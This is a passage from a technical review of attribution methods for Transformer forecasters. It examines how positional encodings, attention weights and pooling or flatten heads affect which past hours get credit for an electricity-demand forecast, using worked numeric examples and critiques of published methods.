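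Suppose a forecaster takes the larger of two heads' outputs and both equal 3 kWh. Scaling either head alone to zero leaves the forecast at 3 kWh, so every weight in both heads gets a score of zero. The scores add up to the change from the reference, as completeness requires, but that change is zero, so the scores attribute none of the 3 kWh to any weight.

Ouyang and colleagues redesigned the network to avoid this. Their model detects when a person wearing smart glasses switches tasks, based on events such as blinks and head movements. It has one attention head, and they removed the residual connection around it, so everything the model uses must pass through attention. With zero attention, the output is always 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean a switch is more likely. In one two-second window, attention to a long period without head movement contributed −0.423, lowering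 the output to 0.001.

The attributions were fairly consistent across 165 trained models. To check them, Ouyang and colleagues retrained the model on selected types of event and measured how well it ranked windows with a switch above those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.891 when retrained on just the event with the largest attribution, a still head, but only 0.776 when retrained on the seven events with the smallest attributions. This shows that the attributions identified informative events, but it is weaker evidence about what the original model used because the model was retrained.

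The redesign is an improvement because it gives a fixed reference, but a fixed reference is not necessarily neutral. The value 0.424 is the model's output when all attention weights are zero, which a softmax can never produce. It happens to lie near the middle of the scale. A demand forecast has no such midpoint, and the same procedure would measure contributions from a fixed number of kilowatt-hours that might be far from demand on an ordinary day.

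The full model scored 0.909, against 0.918 for a Transformer that reads the raw signals, and the difference was not statistically significant. A small classifier may therefore lose little accuracy when its attribution is made cleaner. Ouyang and colleagues did not test how removing the residual connection affects accuracy by itself, or whether a forecaster with several layers could work without it. Applying their method to an existing forecaster would also require changing the network, and the attributions would then explain the new network's forecasts.

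## How positional encodings mix time with value

In the three-hour example, the projected values of 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0 kWh depend on both the readings and their positions in the window. Sinusoidal and learned encodings are part of every token vector, so they enter both the attention scores and the value vectors. An attribution may therefore credit a reading with a contribution that its position would have made anyway.

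### Position in the attention scores

Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the reading at step $j$ and $p_j$ its position vector, so that the token vector is $e_j + p_j$. The attention score between query $i$ and key $j$ multiplies one such sum by another, which gives four terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big[\underbrace{e_iW_Q(e_jW_K)^\top}_{\text{reading–reading}} + \underbrace{e_iW_Q(p_jW_K)^\top}_{\text{reading–position}} + \underbrace{p_iW_Q(e_jW_K)^\top}_{\text{position–reading}} + \underbrace{p_iW_Q(p_jW_K)^\top}_{\text{position–position}}\Big].$$

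The position–position term does not depend on the data, so it is the same for every window, and anyone with access to the model can compute it once for the first layer. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, adding to one time step's score multiplies its weight relative to the others. If the position–position term is 1.5 higher for the hour exactly one day back than for its neighbours, that hour's weight relative to theirs is about 4.5 times what it would otherwise be, whatever the readings. This term alone could produce daily spikes in an attention map.

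Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, used this expansion to criticise added encodings in text models. They plotted the four terms for a trained BERT and found that the two mixed terms looked uniform across positions. They think this is because a word can appear almost anywhere in a text. A term that is equal for all keys cancels in the softmax, so the mixed terms did little to shape the weights.

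That reason may not apply to electricity demand. If every window starts at midnight, the positions for 3 a.m. nearly always hold low readings, and a network could learn to use this link between position and value.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found that the position–position term often dominates attention scores in text models. In more than 43% of GPT-2's attention heads, the positional part alone peaked at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. In such heads, the positional part favours nearby tokens whatever their content. High weights on the last few hours of a demand series could have the same origin, so they are weak evidence that those readings mattered.

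### Position in the value vectors

The same sum passes through the value matrix. The projected value of step $j$ splits into

$$u_j = \underbrace{w\cdot(e_jW_V)}_{\text{value part}} + \underbrace{w\cdot(p_jW_V)}_{\text{position part}},$$

and the attention weight multiplies both parts. Suppose the three projected values split as follows.

| Past hour | Weight | Value part | Position part | Contribution of value part | Contribution of position part | Total |
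|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.24 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The second hour contributes most overall, but three quarters of its contribution comes from its position. Without the position parts, the first hour contributes most. An attention map would also rank the first hour highest, but only because its attention weight happens to be large.

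The position parts are fixed numbers, but their contribution to the forecast depends on the attention weights, which change with the readings. If different readings changed the weights to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 but left the projected values the same, the forecast would rise from 0.56 to 1.13 kWh. The position parts would account for 0.54 kWh of that rise and the value parts for 0.03 kWh. An attribution that discards the position parts can therefore miss a large effect of the readings on the forecast.

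### Time step, clock or constant?

There are at least three defensible ways to assign the position part. It can stay with the time step that carried it, go into a separate entry for timing, or go partly into a constant. The constant is possible because the weights sum to one, so the forecast would include the average of the three position parts, 0.47, however the attention was divided. All three ways account for the full 0.56 kWh.

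| Where the position part goes | First hour | Second hour | Third hour | Outside the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To its time step | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0 |
| To a separate timing entry | 0.24 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.29 |
| Average to a constant, the rest to the time steps | −0.22 | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0.47 |

The first hour's score even changes sign. A grid operator who asks which readings raised the forecast should probably use the separate entry for the position part, because changing the 6 p.m. reading would not change its position. Someone who wants to know which parts of the week the network draws on could reasonably keep the position part in each hour's score.

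The meaning of the timing entry depends on how the windows were cut. If the utility always forecasts at midnight, a given position is always the same hour of the day, and the encoding can store that evenings are busy. If it forecasts every hour, the same position is 6 p.m. in one window and 7 p.m. in the next, so the encoding records only how long ago a reading was taken.

Beyond the first layer nobody can read $e_j$ and $p_j$ off the token vector, because attention and the feed-forward layers have mixed them. Song and Zhong's solution is to estimate the parts from averages. They run thousands of texts through a model and write the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ as

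$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at that position minus $\mu$, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over that text minus $\mu$, and the last term is whatever remains. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar decomposition by averages, which also separates a constant mean vector from each position's offset.

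In GPT-2 and BERT, the positional part averaged 0.76 to 0.84 of the size of the centred vectors across layers. It was nearly perpendicular to the part that describes the text, which makes the two easier to tell apart. Applying the method to demand data would need care. If all windows start at midnight, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ for the 6 p.m. position would contain the usual 6 p.m. demand as well as the encoding, because it comes from an average over windows.

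Position may also become harder to find in deeper layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Token in Transformer-based Time Series Forecasting*, trained three-layer versions of a standard Transformer, PatchTST and iTransformer on weather and electricity data. The mutual information between the encoding and the input to each attention layer, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, fell with depth. When they added the encoding again at every layer, the standard Transformer's squared error on the weather data dropped from 0.379 to 0.339, and PatchTST's from 0.259 to 0.250. Adding it again also makes attribution harder, because it puts fresh position information into each layer's value vectors.

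### Deleting a reading but not its position

Deletion tests and baseline inputs both depend on being able to remove a reading, but when the positional encoding is added, setting a reading to zero still leaves $p_j$ in the token. The table shows three ways of removing the second hour from the example, assuming the remaining tokens' scores stay the same.

| What happens to the second hour | Forecast | Change from 0.56 |
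|---|---|---|
| Its value part becomes zero, with weights unchanged | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| Its token disappears and the third hour keeps its position | −0.06 | −0.62 |
| Its token disappears and the third hour moves up to fill the gap | 0.13 | −0.43 |

In the last row, the third hour receives the second position's 1.5, so its projected value rises from −1.0 to 0.3. The test therefore alters two hours, although it is meant to remove only one.

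Work on images favours dropping tokens over masking their values. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) finds that dropping patches from an image Transformer distorts its predictions less than blacking them out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which a convolutional network misclassified images with masked regions, while Transformers that discarded those patches still classified them correctly. The remaining patches need to keep their original positional encodings, or the model will treat them as if they had moved. Dropping tokens is harder in PatchTST, because its flatten head expects a final vector from every position.

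The problem for integrated gradients is how to set the baseline for the positional encoding. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, recommends an all-zero embedding for text. It concedes that this is not a valid input, but argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a natural limit for an unimportant word. This argument doesn't extend to positions. In a sinusoidal encoding, each sine is paired with a cosine of the same angle, so every position vector has length $\sqrt{d/2}$ and none is closer to zero than another.

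Other researchers keep the positions in place and change only the content:

- Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, explain models that compare two texts. Their baseline is a row of padding tokens as long as the original text. They also shift the model's outputs so that this baseline always scores zero, which requires further training and cost their best model 1.7 points of correlation with human similarity ratings.
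- *XU-RS* (2026) explains a language model's uncertainty about medical exam questions. It swaps in the embeddings of another prompt but retains the original prompt's positions and mask. The same reference prompt can give a different output when the model processes it normally, so the method includes a check of how large that difference is.
- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the baseline. Its model learned to fill in masked words at every position, so the mask has a trained meaning of "no information here". Zero vectors and padding have no such meaning for models that only predict the next word.

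The last idea looks the most promising for forecasting, because a network trained to fill in masked patches would have a baseline of the same kind. For an ordinary forecaster, which would not have one, the best substitute is probably an average week with the positional encodings left in place.

If we hold the weights fixed in the example and set the baseline's value parts to zero, the scores depend on whether the baseline keeps the positional encodings. Keeping them gives scores of 0.24, 0.15 and −0.12, with 0.29 left in the baseline forecast, while dropping them gives 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10. Two analysts could therefore run the same software on the same forecast and name different hours as the most influential.

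### Encodings that stay out of the value vectors

Much of this problem comes from adding the positional encoding to the token. Other designs apply it only to the attention scores, at least in the first layer.

| Encoding | In the first layer's value vectors? | How position enters the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal or learned, added to tokens | Yes | Four added terms |
| Relative bias, including ALiBi | No | One added term that depends on the gap |
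| Untied | No | One added term with its own matrices |
| Rotary | No | Multiplied with the content |

A relative bias is the easiest to interpret, because the score is a content term plus a number that depends on the gap between time steps. Some relative encodings are more complex. According to Ke and colleagues, Shaw and colleagues added a vector for the gap to each key and also tried adding one to the value vectors, which brings position back into the value path. Adding it to the value vectors didn't improve results much.

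Ke and colleagues proposed the untied encoding, which drops the two mixed terms and gives positions their own query and key matrices. It raised BERT's average score on a standard set of language tasks from 82.96 to 84.47, but they also changed how the class token handles position, so the gain may not come from the separation alone. Irani and Metsis describe the same method as keeping all four terms, so anyone who wants attention scores without the mixed terms will need to check which version a library implements.

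Ouyang and colleagues made a similar separation in their classifier of task switches. They add a vector for each event's actual time to the queries and keys but not to the values, which contain the event's type and duration. Encoding real timestamps worked slightly but consistently better than encoding the order of events. In such a model, the position terms in the value path are zero, so an event's timestamp can affect the output only through the attention weights.

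Rotary encoding also leaves the value vectors alone, but it makes the scores harder to divide. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, rewrite its score by treating each pair of entries in a query or key as an arrow with length $\mu$ and angle $\varphi$:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_c \mu_{q_{ic}}\,\mu_{k_{jc}}\cos\big((j-i)\,\theta_c + \varphi_{k_{jc}} - \varphi_{q_{ic}}\big).$$

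The content sets both the lengths and the starting angles of the query and key. A component that turns by 15 degrees per hour completes a circle in a day. If the query and key start at the same angle, the score peaks at gaps of 0, 24 and 48 hours. A reading that turns the key by 30 degrees moves those peaks by two hours. There is no separate position term to report, because the lags at which the head's score peaks depend on the readings.

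Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested whether this mixing matters with a task in which the model must find the character a given number of places to the left or right of another. A Transformer with rotary encoding got 11% right, while their alternative, in which content sets the lengths and position sets the angles, got 95%. They designed the task to require this separation, and the improvement on ordinary text was much smaller. In their smallest model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 21.55 to 21.33. Rotary models evidently manage well without a clean split, but their good performance doesn't make a forecast easier to attribute.

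Position can still enter the network when it is kept out of the first layer's value vectors. Song and Zhong found a positional part in the token vectors of Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding, though it was only 0.07 to 0.21 of the total size. One likely reason is that early tokens have fewer others to attend to. In a forecaster where every token can attend to all the others, the ends of the window could provide positional information instead, since the latest token has neighbours on one side only.

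Many forecasting models also receive calendar features, such as the hour of the day and the day of the week. If the input window always starts at midnight, a time step's position also determines its hour, so the positional encoding and the calendar features duplicate information and the network can take the time of day from either. Zeroing the demand at 6 p.m. also leaves the calendar entry in the token. Grouping the encoding with the calendar features as "timing" and scoring the group seems more sensible than trusting separate scores for each.

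### Passing relevance to positions

In June 2025, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, proposed a way to give positions their own scores. They observe that versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for Transformers, including AttnLRP, treat position as a constant and give it nothing. Their method, PA-LRP, redefines the input as a list of pairs,

$$\big(E_i,\,(P_{i,1},\dots,P_{i,K})\big),$$

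where $E_i$ is the content of token $i$ and $P_{i,k}$ its positional information in layer $k$. An added encoding needs only one $P_i$ per token, because it enters once, while a rotary encoding acts in every layer.

For an added encoding, the rule divides the relevance $R(z_i)$ of the combined vector in proportion to what each part supplied:

$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon},$$

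where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rule works entry by entry. If each token in the three-hour example were a single number, the second hour's relevance of 0.60 would divide into 0.15 for the reading and 0.45 for the position, the same as in the direct calculation. Sinusoidal encodings follow the same rule, with the sines and cosines as a fixed table.

A rotary encoding multiplies each query and key by a rotation matrix instead of adding a position vector. PA-LRP follows AttnLRP's equal split and assigns this matrix half of the relevance that reaches each rotated query and each rotated key.

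Bakish and colleagues also prove a lemma that, with an added encoding, the total relevance is the sum of the content's relevance and the positions' relevance. A method that reports only the content's relevance therefore violates conservation, also called completeness. In the example, it would report 0.27 of the 0.56 kWh. They measured the missing share in three sizes of DeiT, an image Transformer, and found 16.75% for the tiny model, 22.39% for the small one and 9.22% for the base one.

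The lemma is correct, but it doesn't apply to a method that stops at the combined vector, before dividing it. Such a method loses nothing, because it credits the position part to the time step. PA-LRP's own final scores don't add up either, because it sums only the positive parts for each token. In the example, this would give 0.24, 0.60 and 0.02, which total 0.86 instead of 0.56. The third hour would also get a positive score, even though it lowers the forecast.

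Another lemma is meant to show that existing rules are unfaithful when a task depends on position. It uses a tiny ALiBi model in which the content has no effect, and standard propagation gives every token zero attribution. But the example omits the softmax and uses identical value vectors for all tokens. With a softmax, the weights would sum to one, so the output would be the same whatever the positions, and zero would be the correct attribution.

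The rule for ALiBi itself is also flawed. It splits the relevance of a gap between the two position numbers. For tokens 168 and 144, which are 24 positions apart, the shares are 168/24 = 7 and 144/24 = 6 times that relevance. The printed formula gives both shares a plus sign, so they add up to 13 times the original relevance. Making the second share negative would correct the total, but the shares would still change if the count started from a different hour, even though ALiBi depends only on the gap.

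### Results on text and images

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP and with a position-only variant that ignores content relevance. For text, one test restores the highest-scored tokens first and another prunes the lowest-scored first. Both measure how much the output differs from the original, so lower scores are better.

| Model and test | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
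| LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews, restoring | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews, restoring | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews, pruning | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice, restoring | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next word, restoring | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

PA-LRP usually beat AttnLRP, by 14.5% on LLaMA-2 and by about 3% on next-word prediction. The 51.41% gain that Bakish and colleagues report for Tiny-LLaMA comes from the position-only variant. The combined method improved by 39% there and did slightly worse than AttnLRP in the pruning test.

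The position-only variant is surprisingly strong, and Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign that position carries much of the signal. But all of these language models use rotary encoding, so the "positional" relevance is half of the relevance that reached the queries and keys in each layer, and those vectors depend on the words. The variant may do well because it collects relevance from every layer, rather than because the position of a word matters so much. A model with an added positional encoding would give a cleaner test, since the encoding's vectors contain no content.

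DeiT does have an added positional encoding, and its results were mixed. When the test masked the least relevant patches first, which should leave the predicted class intact, PA-LRP beat AttnLRP by an average of 3.97 points. When the test masked the most relevant patches first, PA-LRP was worse in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points, including both comparisons for the tiny model. A grid operator wants the top-ranked hours to be the ones that move the forecast, and the second test is closer to measuring that.

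PA-LRP also outlined objects slightly better than AttnLRP. On the tiny model, its overlap with the true outline was 55.92%, compared with 52.85% for AttnLRP. This is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness, because a network can recognise an object from only part of it, such as a bird from its beak.

None of these experiments involved forecasts. The rule for added encodings would be easy to apply to PatchTST, where it could separate "this patch had high demand" from "this patch was a day ago". It remains unclear whether the resulting scores would pass a deletion test on a forecaster. The positive-only sum would also have to be removed, because a forecast attribution needs to show which hours lowered the forecast.

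### PatchTST with rotary encoding

In a May 2026 study, Yıldırım avoided mixing time with value by replacing PatchTST's learned positional encoding with a rotary one, which Yıldırım expected to generalise better and give cleaner activations in the feed-forward layer. The study tested for superposition, which is common in language models and means that a model packs more features into its vectors than they have dimensions. To find these features, Yıldırım used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. If the vectors contained a position signal, some of those features might simply stand for "third patch" or "last patch".

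The model had one layer and used between 16 and 128 numbers per token. It forecast about as well as the published three-layer PatchTST on most of the eight standard datasets. Yıldırım trained autoencoders on the feed-forward activations, with feature lists half, one and four times as long as the activation vector. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction gave almost the same forecasts each time. The shortest and longest lists differed by only 0.214% on average, whereas superposition should have made the longer list clearly better.

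Yıldırım then multiplied the ten most active features by five. This changed the forecasts by 0.031 on average and never by more than 0.061, on a scale where each series has a standard deviation of about 1. But setting all of the layer's activations to zero raised the error on 28 of 32 tasks, with a 131% increase on the shortest electricity forecasts.

This suggests that a short list of internal features would explain little of a forecast, even with no added position signal to interfere. However, the evidence comes from a modified PatchTST, and Yıldırım did not compare rotary encoding with learned encodings, so the claim that rotary encoding gives cleaner activations is reasonable but untested. According to the abstract, large portions of the longer lists stayed inactive, but on most datasets under 7% of the features did, and the share exceeded 60% only on the traffic data.

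With rotary encoding, the feed-forward layer still receives information about position, because the attention weights depend on the gaps between patches and the averages that reach the layer therefore differ from one position to the next. Some of the features in Yıldırım's lists could still be about time.

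## How pooling and other output heads hide or keep the time axis

Some output heads give every final token vector its own term in the formula for the forecast. Others merge the vectors into one first, which makes it harder to trace a forecast back to particular hours.

### Mean pooling

Mean pooling averages the $N$ final vectors $z_i$. With a linear output, the forecast is

$$\hat y = b + w\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i = b + \sum_i \frac{w\cdot z_i}{N}.$$

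The second form is an exact sum with one term per final token, so anyone with access to the network can still compute what each token added. The plain gradient equals $w/N$ for every final token, whatever the forecast, so a gradient map over these tokens is flat and doesn't show how much each one added.

But the terms belong to final tokens, and a final token already mixes several hours. So far, the three-hour example has had one query, with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With mean pooling, each hour supplies a query with its own row of weights. Suppose the rows are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the projected values are still 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0 kWh. Each cell below is an attention weight times a projected value, divided by three and rounded.

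| Final token | From first reading | From second reading | From third reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.027 | 0.067 | −0.033 | 0.060 |
| Second | 0.007 | 0.467 | −0.033 | 0.440 |
| Third | 0.020 | 0.200 | −0.033 | 0.187 |
| Total | 0.053 | 0.733 | −0.100 | 0.687 |

The forecast is 0.687 kWh. The right-hand column divides it among the final tokens, and the bottom row divides it among the readings. The third hour's final token adds 0.187 kWh, but that hour's reading subtracts 0.100 kWh, so a heat map of the final tokens would show a grid operator the wrong sign for the reading's effect.

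The bottom row has a simple formula:

$$\hat y = b + \sum_j \bar\alpha_j u_j, \qquad \bar\alpha_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \alpha_{ij}.$$

Mean pooling replaces the single row of attention weights with the column means, here 0.533, 0.367 and 0.1. The first hour still has the largest weight and the smallest contribution. A residual connection would add a term, $w\cdot x_j/N$, for every hour, giving each reading a small direct route to the forecast. With more than one layer, the column means are not enough, and the reader must again trace contributions through tokens that combine several hours.

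### A nonlinear network after the pool

Some models pass the pooled vector through another small network, and the readings' contributions then no longer add up exactly to the forecast. Suppose this network subtracts 0.5 from the pooled value and replaces any negative result with zero. The forecast becomes 0.187 kWh. Removing each reading's contribution from the pool one at a time, with the attention weights fixed, changes the forecast by 0.053, 0.187 and −0.100. These changes add up to only 0.140 because removing the second reading's contribution of 0.733 can lower the forecast no further than zero. Dividing the remaining 0.047 among the readings requires a convention, such as Shapley values or integrated gradients, and a baseline.

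Chain-of-Influence, the clinical model of Li and Padman, has this design. It multiplies each final Transformer state by a learned weight for its time step, averages the results and feeds the average to a two-layer network. Its score for a single measurement multiplies the measurement by its embedding weights, a set of feature weights and the time weight, leaving out the Transformer layers and the two-layer network. The score also sums the embedding entries without weighting them by output coefficients, so an entry that lowers the predicted risk counts the same as one that raises it. The scores therefore need not add up to the prediction or have the right sign.

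### Flatten heads

A flatten head gives each position its own weights $w_i$, so the formula changes to

$$\hat y = b + \sum_i w_i\cdot z_i = b + \sum_j\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,(w_i\cdot v_j),$$

where the second form holds for the one-layer example. To see the effect with small numbers, suppose each $w_i$ is the same vector $w$ times a position weight $g_i$. The contribution of reading $j$ is then $u_j\sum_i g_i\alpha_{ij}$. Position weights of −1, 0.5 and 1 give contributions of −0.01, 1.10 and −0.05 kWh and a forecast of 1.04. The first hour has a positive projected value and the most attention on average, yet it now lowers the forecast, because the token that draws on it most has a negative position weight. Mean pooling can't do this, since all its position weights are $1/N$.

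In practice, a flatten head also has separate weights for each forecast hour. In PatchTST, the term for last night's patch can differ in size and sign between the 6 p.m. and 3 a.m. forecasts, and both terms are exact. This is an advantage over any head that merges the tokens first, though each term still belongs to a final token, not to the input patch itself.

*Patch Attention Wisely* (2026) proves how much freedom the separate weights add in a restricted case. The forecaster is linear, with one coefficient for every reading in every patch, and the coefficients form a matrix with a row for each patch. A pooling head that weights patches by position alone, and applies the same linear function to each, can only produce a matrix of rank one, which means it scales a single pattern of coefficients from patch to patch. With $m$ such heads the rank is at most $m$. A forecast that uses the rise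 in demand yesterday evening and the average demand a week ago needs two patterns, and therefore at least two pooling heads. A flatten head that reads the patches directly could give each patch its own pattern. The bound applies to one layer with no residual or feed-forward path. It fails once the weights depend on the content or the network gets deeper, so it helps explain how the two heads differ but is little guide to what a full-size forecaster can do.

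*MoHETS* (2026) uses a small stack of convolutions instead of a flatten head, arguing that flattening destroys the local temporal structure of the patches and needs too many parameters. It is true that a flatten head does not mark patches 20 and 21 as neighbours. But "destroys" is too strong for attribution, because every patch keeps a fixed slot in the joined vector, so we can still tell which weights apply to it.

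In PatchTST, past values also affect the forecast through rescaling, which token scores don't capture. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) describes how the model rescales each series to a mean of zero and a standard spread before cutting it into patches, then restores the original mean and spread at the end. If a faulty meter records zero instead of 50 kWh for one hour of a week, the mean falls by about 0.3 kWh. By itself, restoring this lower mean takes about 0.3 kWh off every hour of the forecast, however much attention the patch with the faulty reading receives.

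### What the other heads let a reader recover

Most of the remaining heads fit the same formula with different position weights. The table applies them to the example, treating each final vector as a single number.

| Head | Position weights | First reading | Second reading | Third reading | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last state | 0, 0, 1 | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| Mean pooling | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.053 | 0.733 | −0.10 | 0.687 |
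| Attention pooling | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.058 | 0.64 | −0.10 | 0.598 |
| Max pooling | 0, 1, 0 | 0.02 | 1.40 | −0.10 | 1.32 |
| Flatten | −1, 0.5, 1 | −0.01 | 1.10 | −0.05 | 1.04 |

With a last-state head, as in the earlier sections, only the latest token's row of attention matters in the final layer. The gradient with respect to every other final token is zero, but earlier hours can still affect the forecast because their information reaches the latest token through attention. A class token also leaves a single row of weights to inspect, but its own content is learned in training rather than taken from any hour, so its residual path carries no reading of its own.

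Attention pooling adds a list of weights that enter the forecast directly, but they apply to the final tokens rather than the readings. In the example, the third token gets 0.8 of the pooling weight even though its reading lowers the forecast, and the second reading contributes 0.64 kWh even though the token at its position has a pooling weight of 0.1. The network computes these weights from the tokens, so changing a reading also changes the weights.

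Max pooling takes the largest value of each vector entry across all tokens, so different tokens can supply different entries. A reader can list which token supplied each entry, and with a linear output the forecast is an exact sum of those tokens' contributions. The gradient is informative here because it is zero for every entry a token did not supply. But a token whose value is just below the maximum gets no attribution for that entry. If two evenings had almost the same peak, only one would appear in the attribution, and deleting it would hardly change the forecast because the other would supply nearly the same value.

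The head is easy to change after training. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) compared six pooling methods on MOMENT, a pretrained time-series Transformer, including on forecasts of the next 96 steps. It kept MOMENT frozen and trained only a linear head and any learnable pooling weights. All six versions start from the same final token vectors, so two of them could divide credit among those vectors quite differently even though the encoder computed the same thing.

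### Position in the channels of a pooled vector

Mean pooling is permutation-invariant, so shuffling the final vectors leaves the average unchanged. It is tempting to conclude that a pooled vector contains no information about time. It can contain all of it. Suppose the final vectors have $N$ entries, and the earlier layers put the reading from step $i$ in entry $i$ and leave the rest at zero. The average is then

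$$\frac{1}{N}(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_N),$$

which is the whole window in order. A linear output can give each hour any coefficient it likes, exactly as a flatten head would. Keeping 168 hours apart like this takes 168 entries, but a cruder version with one entry for "yesterday evening" would take very few.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* that image networks can learn to do this. They placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise blank grid and trained a convolutional network to identify which cell it was in. The network's last operation was mean pooling over the whole image, with one channel (one entry of the pooled vector) for each cell. It was right 100% of the time on grids of 9, 25 and 49 cells.

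They then trained a version with a linear layer after the pool, and randomly shuffled the channels between the two. Accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4% on the three grids. Shuffling reduced accuracy much less when the task was to recognise the object instead, from 82.6% to 73.6% on the smallest grid. Islam and colleagues conclude that the order of the channels carries position, while information about the object mostly doesn't depend on that order. The shuffled network still did far better than chance on the largest grid, where guessing would get 2%, so some information about position must survive in another form, perhaps in the overall spread of the values.

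The first network was trained only to predict position, so its perfect score shows that position information can survive pooling, but not that an ordinary network keeps it. Islam and colleagues also studied networks trained to label the parts of an image, and found that these networks' predictions relied more on the channels that encoded position than on randomly chosen channels.

A pooled forecasting model may make full use of when a reading occurred even though the pool gives every position the same weight. Equal pooling weights are therefore not evidence that the model ignores timing.

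### Scoring each time step before aggregating

A model can instead make a separate prediction from each final vector and then combine the predictions. The idea comes from multiple instance learning, in which a model trains on labelled bags of unlabelled items. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) treats a time series as the bag and its time points as the items. Its framework, MILLET, replaces the mean pooling in existing convolutional classifiers. In the table, $f$ is the classifier and $a_j$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that a small attention network computes from $z_j$.

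| Pooling | Output | What a reader gets for each time point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $f\big(\tfrac1N\sum_j z_j\big)$ | No score |
| Attention | $f\big(\tfrac1N\sum_j a_j z_j\big)$ | One weight, the same for all classes |
| Instance | $\tfrac1N\sum_j f(z_j)$ | A signed score for each class |
| Additive | $\tfrac1N\sum_j f(a_j z_j)$ | A signed score for each class |
| Conjunctive | $\tfrac1N\sum_j a_j f(z_j)$ | A signed score for each class |

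Early and colleagues proposed conjunctive pooling, in which the attention network and the classifier both receive the unweighted vectors. A time point scores highly only if the attention network gives it a large weight and the classifier detects strong evidence in it. Accuracy over 85 real datasets rose slightly, from 0.841 with mean pooling to 0.846 with conjunctive pooling. Attention pooling did poorly in deletion tests, which they expected because its weights can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

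If $f$ is linear, reversing the order does not change the output. Instance pooling and mean pooling give the same result because the average of the predictions equals the prediction from the average. This applies to MILLET, whose classifier is a single linear layer. Early and colleagues note that a positional encoding added just before mean pooling would be lost in the average. With a linear classifier, it is also lost in instance pooling, since it adds the same constant to the averaged prediction for every series.

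A reader can therefore also get signed scores from an ordinary mean-pooled network. Class activation mapping, an older method, applies the classifier's weights to each final vector. Early and colleagues compared it with MILLET on WebTraffic, a synthetic dataset in which each series covers a week in 1,008 steps and, in nine classes out of ten, contains an inserted pattern at a known place. On a score for how well the ranking of time points matched that place, where 1 is perfect, class activation mapping averaged 0.607 and the best MILLET variants 0.612. On the strongest of the three networks, class activation mapping was slightly ahead, at 0.707 against 0.704. Because a linear classifier's weights can be multiplied by each vector to get these scores, Rehman and Mondal's statement that no prediction for a single time point is left to report after averaging is true only of the network's printed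 output.

The order of pooling and $f$ matters more when $f$ is nonlinear. In the three-hour example, suppose $f$ again subtracts 0.5 and replaces negative results with zero. Applying $f$ to each final token before averaging turns 0.18, 1.32 and 0.56 into 0, 0.82 and 0.06. The forecast is 0.293 kWh, the sum of the three tokens' contributions of 0, 0.273 and 0.020. Pooling first gave a different forecast, 0.187 kWh, which could not be divided exactly among the tokens. A model can therefore have a nonlinear head and still produce a forecast that is an exact sum of token contributions, if the nonlinearity comes before the pool.

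### Averaging only the strongest evidence

Rehman and Mondal designed their own classifier, SEA-Net, in response to three weaknesses in conjunctive pooling. All classes share one attention weight per time point, the weights don't sum to a fixed total, and averaging over a long series dilutes a short event. The first weakness has a close parallel in forecasting, where one weight per past hour would have to serve all 24 forecast hours.

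Their preferred head gives each class its own attention weights, then averages only the largest tenth of the weighted scores (101 of the 1,008 time points on WebTraffic). The table compares two versions with MILLET, which they retrained using the same recipe.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILLET | 423,707 | 0.888 | 0.681 |
| SEA-Net, smaller encoder | 41,324 | 0.931 | 0.765 |
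| SEA-Net, gated encoder | 61,740 | 0.955 | 0.750 |

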